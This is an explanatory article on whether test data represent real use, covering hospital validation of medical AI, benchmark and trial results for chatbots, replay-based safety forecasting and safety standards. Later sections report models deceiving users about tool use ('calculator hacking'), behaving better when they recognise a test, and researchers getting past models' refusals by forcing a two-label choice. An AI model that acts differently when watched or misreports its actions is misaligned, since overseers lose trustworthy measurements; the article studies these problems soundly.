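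A driverless service must cover many miles in a new city before its crash record there is informative. If no event of a given type happens in *n* miles, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Suppose human drivers in the city have four injury crashes per million miles. After a million driverless miles without one, the upper limit is three per million, so the cars' rate might be only 25% lower than the human rate. Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so an operator would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles, across all its cities, in February 2026.

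Insurers handle sparse records with credibility weighting, which combines a city's own results with those from elsewhere and gives the local results more weight as miles accumulate. In the first months, the estimate therefore comes almost entirely from other cities. A city can get local evidence sooner by counting events that are more common than crashes, such as illegal passes of school buses. To do this, it needs cameras or access to the operator's records.

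## Testing a medical model at the hospital that will use it

A hospital can test a model by running it on its own patients before staff rely on the results, much as a driverless taxi company learns about a new city by driving there with a specialist behind the wheel. Such a test takes time and money, so it matters how often models get worse when they move. The failures described so far are a poor guide to how often that happens, because researchers and journalists tend to write about models that went wrong.

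### How often performance falls

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies of 86 algorithms that read medical images. All the studies had published both an internal and an external test. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

| Change in AUC from internal to external test | Algorithms |
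|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

Performance fell at least slightly for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). It fell by 0.05 or more for 42 (49%) and by 0.10 or more for 21 (24%). Chance would produce about as many large rises as large falls, so it can't explain 42 large falls and only 4 large rises. Some internal scores may have been too high, for example if developers had picked the version that did best on their own data.

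Yu and colleagues found no association between the size of the fall in performance and any study characteristic they recorded, so a hospital can't use those characteristics to tell whether a model will be among the quarter that do much worse. Their sample also includes only models whose developers published an external test, and developers with poor results may have been less likely to publish.

Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found a similar pattern in 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison. Performance was on average 6% worse in the external test, and 60 of the studies (78%) reported a drop of 10% or less. The largest drop was 44%.

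Average performance can fall only slightly in external tests even when results vary widely between studies. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* combines studies of models that detect lupus, an autoimmune disease. Pooled sensitivity was 0.92 in the 20 studies with only an internal test and 0.90 in the 9 with an external one, but the 95% prediction interval for a further external study ran from 0.32 to 0.99. Some of that spread comes from differences between the models, since each study tested its own.

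*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) compares models with clinicians by the average share of cases each got right. It combines 171 studies, with 209,772 patients in total, of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. Some of the studies took place in the country or city where the model was developed, and others elsewhere.

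| Where the study took place | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% |

The models were 8.8 points less accurate at new sites, while clinicians' accuracy differed by only one point, so harder cases are unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the two rows come from different studies of different models, so they do not show how one model's accuracy changes when it moves. Clinicians averaged 77.8% over all the studies, higher than either of their figures in the table, so the split must leave some studies out.

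Chen and colleagues conclude that models tested at new sites still perform about as well as clinicians, because the 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant. But a non-significant difference does not establish equal performance. In lower-middle-income countries, the models scored 76.7% and the clinicians 82.2%. This difference was not significant either, probably because fewer than 5% of the studies came from such countries. Chen and colleagues also warn that where specialists are scarce and overworked, a model could match local clinicians and still not be good enough.

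### A local acceptance test, step by step

In a local acceptance test, a site tries a model on its own data before putting it to use. A hospital that wants a model to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays, for example, would first test it on its own X-rays. As defined in the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the test can take place on a separate system with no connection to patient care, or after release to a few qualified users.

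The hospital first writes down what staff will do when the model flags a patient, which patients the model is for, and which version it is testing. If the maker later updates the model, the test result applies only to the old version.

Next, the hospital collects consecutive cases, meaning every eligible patient from a fixed starting date. The cases need to cover nights, weekends and every machine in use. Because they reflect the site's own proportions and any unlisted peculiarities, they test both premise 2 (that the data match the site) and premise 3 (that no hidden difference affects the output). A hand-picked sample may leave out difficult cases, such as blurred images taken at night. The hospital should also count the images the model rejects, since rejections caused much of the trouble in the Thai eye clinics.

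The hospital then needs a reference label for each case. Two radiologists can read every X-ray without seeing the model's output, with a third to settle disagreements. Labels taken from existing records take less work to collect but, as with sepsis, they repeat any mistakes the hospital's doctors made. The hospital can also use its labels to test premise 4, that the task is the same, because its radiologists may define pneumonia differently from the developers.

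The analyst reports results by subgroup as well as overall. The College wants users to understand how the imaging machine's make and model, the protocol, image quality and patients' characteristics may affect a model's results. In the pneumonia study at Mount Sinai, a network could identify which department had taken an X-ray, so a careful hospital would report results for the wards and the emergency department separately.

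The hospital sets the alarm threshold on one part of the sample and measures performance on the rest, because a threshold looks better on the cases used to choose it. A threshold chosen on few cases can also be far from its intended sensitivity. If it catches 63 of 70 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity is 81% to 95%.

The tests described so far can use archived data. In silent running, the model receives live data and the hospital records its output without showing it to staff. This exposes problems that archived data hides, such as images that arrive late or a missing data feed. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends silent running as an intermediate step before bedside use. Because staff never see the alarms, the model cannot influence the labels. This also means that silent running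 cannot show whether staff will act on the alarms or ignore them, so the hospital needs a limited release to find out.

The hospital should set its criteria for going ahead before anyone sees the results. They might include a minimum sensitivity, a maximum number of false alarms per shift, a maximum share of rejected images and a minimum performance for each large subgroup. Someone with no stake in the purchase should apply them. The College recommends an impartial governance group with at least one imaging physician, and would not expect a model's maker to take part in discussing its own product. It also recommends that the group record any risks it accepts and the conditions for withdrawing the model.

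Finally, the hospital lists the events that call for revalidation, which means repeating the test. These include a new version of the model, a new scanner or imaging protocol, a new clinic sending patients, and a change in how doctors define the disease. The hospital can also watch figures that need no labels, such as the daily share of patients the model flags or rejects. A sudden change is a reason to investigate, but the model can become less accurate even while these figures stay steady.

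### How many patients the test needs

The number of sick patients limits what the hospital can learn about missed cases. If the true sensitivity is *s* and the hospital wants to estimate it to within *d* either way, at 95% confidence, it needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / *d*²

positive cases. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139. The hospital then divides by the prevalence to find out how many consecutive patients it must include. The table uses the pneumonia prevalence at Mount Sinai (34%) and at Indiana (1%).

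| Margin of error | Positive cases | Patients at 34% prevalence | Patients at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 35 | 100 | 3,500 |
| ±0.05 | 139 | 410 | 13,900 |
| ±0.03 | 385 | 1,130 | 38,500 |

A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need about eight days to collect 410 patients and about nine months to collect 13,900. Each subgroup that the hospital wants to measure this precisely needs its own 139 cases. If the hospital uses part of the sample to set the threshold, the rest still needs to include 139 cases.

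False alarms are much easier to measure than missed cases. At 1% prevalence, a thousand patients include about 990 without pneumonia, enough to estimate a specificity of 70% to within three percentage points, but only about ten with pneumonia. The hospital would know within a month how many false alarms to expect, but would need most of a year to learn how many cases the model misses.

Labelling only the patients the model flags saves radiologists work, but it gives the positive predictive value and not the sensitivity, because the missed cases are all among the patients it did not flag. If radiologists also label a sample of the unflagged patients, the estimate of sensitivity may still be imprecise. Suppose the model flags 126 of 140 sick patients, a sensitivity of 90%, and the other 14 are among 12,500 patients it did not flag. If radiologists label 1,000 of the 12,500, they will find about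 one missed case on average, and each one they find stands for 12.5. There is about a one in three chance that they find none, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 100%. Finding one gives 91%, and finding two gives 83%.

The hospital can also search its archive for 139 past cases of pneumonia and add a few hundred X-rays of patients without it. This is quick, and the artificial prevalence does not by itself change sensitivity or specificity. But the search finds only diagnosed cases, and missed cases may be the most useful for testing. Older images may also come from machines the hospital has since replaced.

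Even 139 cases can give a misleading result. Suppose the hospital requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 85%. The model would have to detect at least 127 of the 139 cases, and a model with a true sensitivity of 90% would do so only about one time in three. For such a model to pass four times in five, the test would need about 360 cases, or 36,000 patients at 1% prevalence. If the hospital instead accepts any measured sensitivity of 85% or more, it will approve more good models and more bad ones. The right choice depends on whether rejecting a good model or approving a bad one would do more harm.

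### Replacing external tests with recurring local ones

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) call for every hospital to test a model before using it and regularly afterwards. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. A pass on one or two such datasets is then treated as proof that the model works generally.

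Their strongest argument concerns models whose inputs describe how a hospital operates as well as the patient's body. They imagine a readmission model that works equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They would want to know how that was possible, since patients, care and record-keeping differ so much among the three. They point out that Epic had already moved towards local testing by deciding to tune its sepsis model to each hospital.

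In their scheme, a hospital tests the model on historical data, runs it silently, and then fine-tunes it on data from the silent phase. They say even small amounts of local data can help. The hospital then needs a second sample to test the retuned model, because the silent-phase data are no longer independent of it.

Quarterly test results are also noisy. The hospital that takes 50 X-rays a day at 1% prevalence sees about 45 cases of pneumonia a quarter. If it investigates whenever measured sensitivity falls below 85%, a model whose true sensitivity stays at 90% will trigger an investigation about one quarter in six. Over two years, the chance of at least one needless investigation is about 75%. To detect a real fall from 90% to 80% reliably by comparing two tests, the hospital would need about 200 cases in each, and each set would take more than a year to collect. Quarterly tests of a model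 for a rare disease are therefore likely to produce false alarms and miss real declines. Testing after a known change, such as a new scanner, is a better use of the radiologists' time because they can concentrate on the images that the change affects.

Small hospitals have the hardest time testing a model, because they may have no data scientist and too few cases for a useful test. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a US government brief based on a 2024 survey, 951 of the 2,080 hospitals had fewer than 100 beds. The College suggests that vendors, a larger health system or a regional group could fill some of the roles. Hospitals could also share test results, although pooled figures may hide a problem at one of them, as they did in the pneumonia study.

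*From bedside to bench*, a review of predictive AI in medicine, opposes replacing external validation, which it calls essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place where it was developed. It agrees that no tool is ever fully validated and that tests must be repeated as patients and care change, but adds that testing becomes harder after deployment.

Hospitals need both external and local tests, at different times. Before buying a model, a hospital has no local results, and results from 20 other hospitals are the best available guide to how much the model's performance varies. A small hospital will depend on external results for longer, since its own take years to become precise. Before switching the model on, a hospital needs to know how the model performs on the hospital's own machines and patients, which external results cannot establish. Youssef and colleagues are right that external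 tests cannot replace local ones, but they do not show that hospitals can do without external tests.

### What the rules ask of manufacturers and hospitals

The FDA reviews medical devices before they go on sale in the United States, but clearance is limited evidence of how a model will perform at a particular hospital. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 2.5% of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by 5 December 2025 to a registered prospective trial, and only three studies measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices*.

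Clearance used to suit changing models poorly, because a significant change could require a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can include in its original application a plan for the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

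Such plans could make Youssef and colleagues' scheme easier to carry out if they covered retuning at each hospital. They also make local testing more important, because the model a hospital tested in January may have changed by June with the FDA's advance agreement. The College therefore asks manufacturers to notify customers before releasing a new version, and encourages them to disclose what their change plan covers and whether performance changed for any subgroup.

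The American College of Radiology's council approved guidance on imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting (American College of Radiology, *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, 2026). The guidance covers choosing a model, testing it locally and monitoring it afterwards, but it states that it is not a set of inflexible rules and does not establish a legal standard of care. Facilities that follow it can earn the College's ARCH-AI recognition, which depends on what they attest to (AHRA, *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI*). The College also runs a registry, Assess-AI, that collects AI results and anonymised radiology reports and shows each practice how its models are doing over time (Radiology Business, *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*). Formal accreditation may follow in spring 2027.

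In joint guidance, the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) tell health systems to ask vendors how they validated a model and whether they can validate it locally, and to decide who will monitor it (Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*). *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, lists testing on local data and regular audits for bias among the recommendations. However, CHAI says that each organisation can interpret the guidance on local validation flexibly, so a hospital could claim to follow it after testing 20 cases or 2,000.

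In 2026 the Joint Commission started a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. One of its five areas covers monitoring and validating performance, but the Joint Commission certifies organisations and does not validate individual AI products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Hackensack Meridian Health announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). A certificate is reasonable evidence that a hospital has procedures for checking its models, but much weaker evidence that any particular model works there.

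### How many American hospitals test locally

A study in *Health Affairs* found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reports. The figures come from a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals (Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

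The government brief gives higher figures for hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Hospitals that evaluated | At least some models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |

The *Health Affairs* figures are close to those for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models in 2023, so the two sources probably agree but count different things. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and 71% of those, or about half of all hospitals, evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy. That year, 79% of the hospitals using predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored models after introducing them.

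These figures probably overstate how much careful testing takes place. Hospitals reported on themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and about half of those invited did not respond. Another 15% said they did not know whether they had evaluated accuracy. The published results don't include the number of cases in each test, which determines whether a hospital could have noticed a fall in sensitivity. The survey covers models connected to the electronic record, so it provides little information about imaging.

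Large hospitals and those in a health system were more likely to test their models. They were also more likely to use predictive AI at all. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in a system used it, compared with 37% of independent ones. The gap in testing will matter more if small independent hospitals start buying these models before they have anyone who can test them.

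## General-purpose models with no defined deployment site

A hospital can run a local acceptance test because it knows its own patients, machines and procedures. The developer of a general-purpose model, which can attempt almost any task given in words or pictures, has no particular site to test it for. Most general-purpose models are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. One model may explain a tax form, translate a letter and advise somebody with chest pain on the same day.

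Premise 1 requires a list of properties that captures what matters about the deployment site. Without a defined site, there is nothing for the list to describe or the test data to match, so calling the data "representative" is meaningless.

A model's overall accuracy depends on the mix of tasks, so it has no single value without a defined site. The choice of mix can also determine which of two models scores higher. Suppose model X is right on 95% of programming questions and 60% of health questions, and model Y on 85% and 80%. If 80% of the questions are about programming and the rest about health, X scores 88% and Y scores 84%. If 80% are about health and the rest about programming, X scores 67% and Y scores 81%.

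### Broad benchmarks

Developers commonly report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A broad collection of benchmarks covers many subjects, but the share of questions on each subject usually reflects how easy they were to collect and mark.

The format of a medical benchmark can matter as much as its subject. Many are multiple-choice, but patients do not give a chatbot answers to choose from. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) removed the answer options, and models' scores fell by 10 to 26 points.

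*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared public collections of skin photographs with 5,811 cases that hospital doctors had referred to dermatologists. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis among its first three in 32% to 49% of public cases, depending on the collection, but in only 25% of hospital cases. Severe conditions made up 44% of the hospital cases and less than 20% of the public ones. When the model also received the referring doctor's notes, its success rate on the hospital cases rose to 39%. It did better when the notes suggested a diagnosis (47%) than when they did not (32%), so some of the gain may come from repeating the doctor's guess.

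As with the specialised skin classifiers, results for one skin tone may not hold for another. In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested GPT-4o on 324 images from the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset. Its sensitivity for melanoma was 100% on skin types I and II, 29% on types III and IV, and 43% on types V and VI.

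These percentages come from very few cancers. The published confidence intervals fit 5 of 5 melanomas on light skin, and 2 of 7 and 3 of 7 in the other two groups. Housley and colleagues report p-values of 0.013 and 0.038 for the two differences from light skin, but their test is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact test gives about 0.03 and 0.08. The evidence on false alarms is stronger because it comes from many more images. GPT-4o wrongly suggested melanoma significantly more often on the darkest skin than on the lightest, but it showed no significant gap in separating benign from malignant lesions, the distinction that should decide whether a patient sees a doctor. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* reports that ChatGPT named the correct diagnosis for 10 of 34 lesions on the lightest skin and 6 of 34 on the darkest, a difference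 that could be due to chance.

### Driving questions in Lima and New York

In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) showed dashcam clips from Lima and New York to ten drivers from each city and to ten vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or video. The drivers and models answered 20 questions about each clip, such as which vehicle had the right of way. Drivers from the two cities gave much the same answers, and the pattern of answers was similar for clips from both cities.

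The study measures whether answers agree with one another, not whether they are correct, so two models that made the same mistake would agree perfectly. Agreement between people and models was also close to zero once the researchers excluded models related to the one that judged the answers. The models could therefore have been equally unreliable in both cities.

The choice of clips may also have hidden a difference between the cities. From 200 clips, the researchers kept the ten from each city on which the models disagreed most. If 30 of Lima's 100 clips were hard for the models and only 10 of New York's were, the final sample would still contain ten hard clips from each city, and the cities would look equally hard. The study also used only 20 five-second clips, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

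### A trial of chatbots for medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, tested how well a model's score when tested alone predicts what happens when people use it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The scenarios were new, so they could not have been in the models' training data.

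The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and had another model play the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
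|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded a little under 50% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

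For every 100 people, a model given the full scenario would have named a relevant condition about 95 times. In the transcripts of the real conversations, the models mentioned one about 69 times, and fewer than 35 people then included one in their answer. About 26 successes were lost in communication from the person to the model, and at least 34 more in communication from the model to the person.

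People often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were right, and people were not good at picking the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

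The full scenarios did not match the partial descriptions that people type (premise 2). The task also changed (premise 4), because the direct test scored the model's answer, while a patient's safety depends on what the patient then does. MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, missed both problems. On its questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real people would do, and their success at naming conditions in each scenario had no relationship with that of real people.

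The participants were imagining an illness, and the models date from 2024. Newer models would probably do better when tested on the scenarios without a user, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

Users with medical training can gain a great deal from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with a model diagnosed correctly 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model. However, when physicians had been right and the model gave wrong advice, they resisted it 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 35% if it had one. The studies used different models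 and tasks, but it is hard to see how a developer could state one figure for a model's effect on medical decisions.

### Samples of real conversations

A developer with many users can treat their past conversations as the population a test should represent. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from the consumer product and found that nearly 80% involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study covered 1.5 million conversations when the service had 700 million weekly users. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%, so a test set that matched the early mix would have been out of date by 2025.

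Categories this broad make poor descriptions for premise 1. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, note that "practical guidance" does not distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who exported their whole ChatGPT histories. When they grouped the conversations by content without fixed categories, they found uses particular to certain countries, including Urdu-English translation in Pakistan and health in India and Brazil. The share of conversations in which people express themselves, such as by describing their feelings, grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more in each country.

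The sample is itself biased, since everyone in it did paid online work through one platform and two-thirds were men. Even a representative sample of all use could hide a failure in one small group, just as a combined crash rate can hide a bad result in one city.

A sample of conversations also overrepresents heavy users. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, people had 162 conversations on average, but the median was 60. They also note that Anthropic's studies of Claude found use heavily concentrated in high-income countries. A test set with the same distribution would contain little evidence about people in other countries, where a developer might hope to expand.

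### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Developers can also use past conversations to test a model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes a random sample of users' messages, along with the conversation leading up to each, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of failure, such as deceiving the user about which tools the new model used. The share of replies with each kind of failure is a forecast of its rate after release.

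The researchers compared these forecasts with about 1.3 million real conversations from four releases. When a failure's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

Forecasting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better for most of the failures whose rates changed substantially. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model pretends to search the web but uses the search tool as a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

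Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, such as imperfect reproduction of the model's tools. These differences resemble acquisition shift between scanners. The team estimates that a perfect replay would have reduced the largest error from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold. The conversations themselves changed less between releases than one might have feared.

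The replays leave out business accounts, programming tools, other companies' applications and any conversation with an attached file. They also stop after one reply, so they would have missed part of the problem in Bean's trial, where people received a correct suggestion and did not act on it.

Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, but an old public collection can partly substitute for them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), also at OpenAI, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free chatbot access. Their forecasts of failure rates for three GPT-5 models were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six failures most connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry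 out a task in many steps. WildChat contains few such conversations, and most of those in the sample had only one or two user messages.

Sample size also limits what a replay can rule out, as it does with crash-free miles. A failure that never occurs in 100,000 replies could still have a true rate of 3 in 100,000. At that rate, even one reply a week to each of 700 million users would produce 21,000 failures a week.

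### Leaving the test to the builder of the application

Many companies build a general-purpose model into their own product. These companies do have a deployment site, with known customers and procedures, so all four premises apply again and the companies can test them. The EU's AI Act supports this division of labour by requiring model developers to document a model's abilities and limits for these companies.

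*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its AI customer-service agents on simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught real faults, including failed calls to the bank's tools. But in these tests, tools that would change a customer's account return invented responses, so the tests do not show how the bank's real systems would behave. Nubank therefore also measures results with live customers before it decides what to deploy.

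The instructions a builder adds to a model can change its behaviour so much that the developer's test results no longer apply. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four cases in which a patient begins with a vague complaint. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the model recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions. Adding an instruction on how to conduct a first consultation reduced this to zero. This was a large change, though in a small test. The instruction did not reliably make the models ask for the decisive facts, so a builder who added it would still need to test the result.

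Somebody who asks ChatGPT about a mole is using the developer's own product, so no other builder can take on the duty. The developer can instead restrict what the model is used for, much as a driverless taxi company restricts the conditions its cars drive in. Several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to classify skin lesions for Andrei and colleagues. The researchers got around the restriction in GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 by forcing a choice between two labels, and these models missed about half the cancers.

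### Claims about dangerous abilities

Some safety claims do not depend on typical use. For example, a developer may claim that a model cannot give anyone serious help in making a biological weapon. A single case of such help would refute the claim, however rare the request.

A representative sample would rarely test the claim. If one conversation in ten million were a serious attempt to get such help, a sample of 1.3 million would have about an 88% chance of containing none. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* therefore recommends targeted tests for rare but severe risks and replays for the range of problems likely to appear in ordinary traffic.

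In a targeted test, specialists try to get the most out of the model. They may give it better tools, more time and many attempts, or retrain it to stop refusing. The argument then depends on the testers having tried at least as hard and as skilfully as any attacker would, rather than on test conditions matching deployment. A success shows that the model can be made to do the task, but a failure is only as informative as the testers' effort was thorough, and a later technique may succeed on the same model.

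Representativeness still matters here, though less, because the test task has to resemble the dangerous one. A model that answers exam questions about viruses may be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Bean's trial is a reason to test how much a model helps people as well as how it answers questions. In this case, a poor result would be reassuring because it would suggest that the model adds little danger.

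### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness breaks premise 3, because whether the model is being tested can change its output and differs between the test data and real use. The X-ray network that recognised the hospital did something similar, but a language model can also reason about what the testers want to see.

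Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This does not show that models consider whether they are being tested when no one asks. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being evaluated 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1.

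Suppose two models each misbehave in 2% of real conversations and never when they recognise a test. If one recognises 22% of tests, its measured rate is 0.78 × 2%, or about 1.6%. If the other recognises 58%, its measured rate is about 0.8%. The developer would report that the second model misbehaves about half as often, although users would see the same rate from both. More test questions of the same kind would reduce the random error in the measured rates but not this bias.

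It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Longterm Wiki describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it mentioned being tested in 0% to 40% of cases instead of about 80%. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that the model had been behaving better because it recognised the tests, but the alteration may also have disturbed it in other ways.

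Replaying conversations with real users largely avoids the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as rarely in replays as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests. Replays work for common failures, but tests of dangerous abilities have to present situations that hardly ever arise in ordinary use, and models may recognize these tests because the situations are so unusual.

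### The EU code of practice and developers' system cards

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Under the code, developers should match tests to the expected context of use, for example by giving the model the tools it will have in planned products or already has in similar ones. Testers should match the skill of people who might misuse the model, and reduce the chance that the model deceives the testers.

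The code thus restores a rough form of premise 1, but it refers to expected use instead of a site. A developer could satisfy the part about tools and still miss the problem in Bean's trial, which was what people typed and what they did with the answer.

Developers report a new model's test results in system cards. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's system cards include an evaluation called "Challenging Prompts", made up of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. A 5% failure rate on these prompts does not mean that 5% of users will see a failure, and it is a poor guide even to whether failures are becoming more common. Williams and colleagues propose that system cards also include forecasts of how often each failure will occur, along with the rates measured after release. Readers could then see errors such as the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking and judge how much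 to trust the next forecast.

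## How safety standards and assurance methods argue that data are representative

A developer who knows where a model will be used can list the conditions there and check whether the data match them. Safety standards assume that developers will do this. The standards differ in how precisely they define a match, and none gives a complete method for checking premise 3, that no hidden difference affects the output.

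### What the standards and the AI Act require

AMLAS, the University of York's method for justifying the safety of learned components, has the most explicit argument about data. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lays it out as a tree of claims. Two claims support the top one, that the data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model. The first is that the developers' requirements for the data are good enough to produce a safe model, which corresponds to premise 1 (description). The second is that the data meet those requirements, and this claim rests on four properties.

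| Property | What developers must show | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data reflect the operating environment and the system's own equipment | Match |
| Completeness | Every feature of concern appears in the data for every class | Match |
| Balance | Each class has enough samples | Match, in part |
| Accuracy | Errors in collecting, processing and labelling stay within limits | Same task, in part |

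Paterson and colleagues consider equal numbers of each class ideal, but classes are rarely equally common at a real site, so balance can conflict with representativeness. No claim in the tree covers premise 3. AMLAS requires a hidden test set of hard cases, which may expose a hidden dependence, but only if the people who collect it happen to include data where that dependence matters. Paterson and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models trained on labelled examples, not for large language models.

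UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, first appeared in 2020. It requires an assurance case that covers the operational design domain and addresses a list of topics and common mistakes. It does not set a minimum score or a test for representativeness, so developers choose their own evidence for premises 1 and 2. It contributes most to premise 3 after release, when operators must track measurable signs that an assumption in the case has failed. If the case assumes that cars stop for school buses, one such sign is the number of times they pass one illegally.

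ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce both known and unknown hazards. An unlisted property that makes the model perform worse is an unknown hazard, so ISO 21448 addresses premise 3 more directly than the other standards. But engineers can look for unknown hazards only by driving and simulating more, and they cannot count the ones they have not found.

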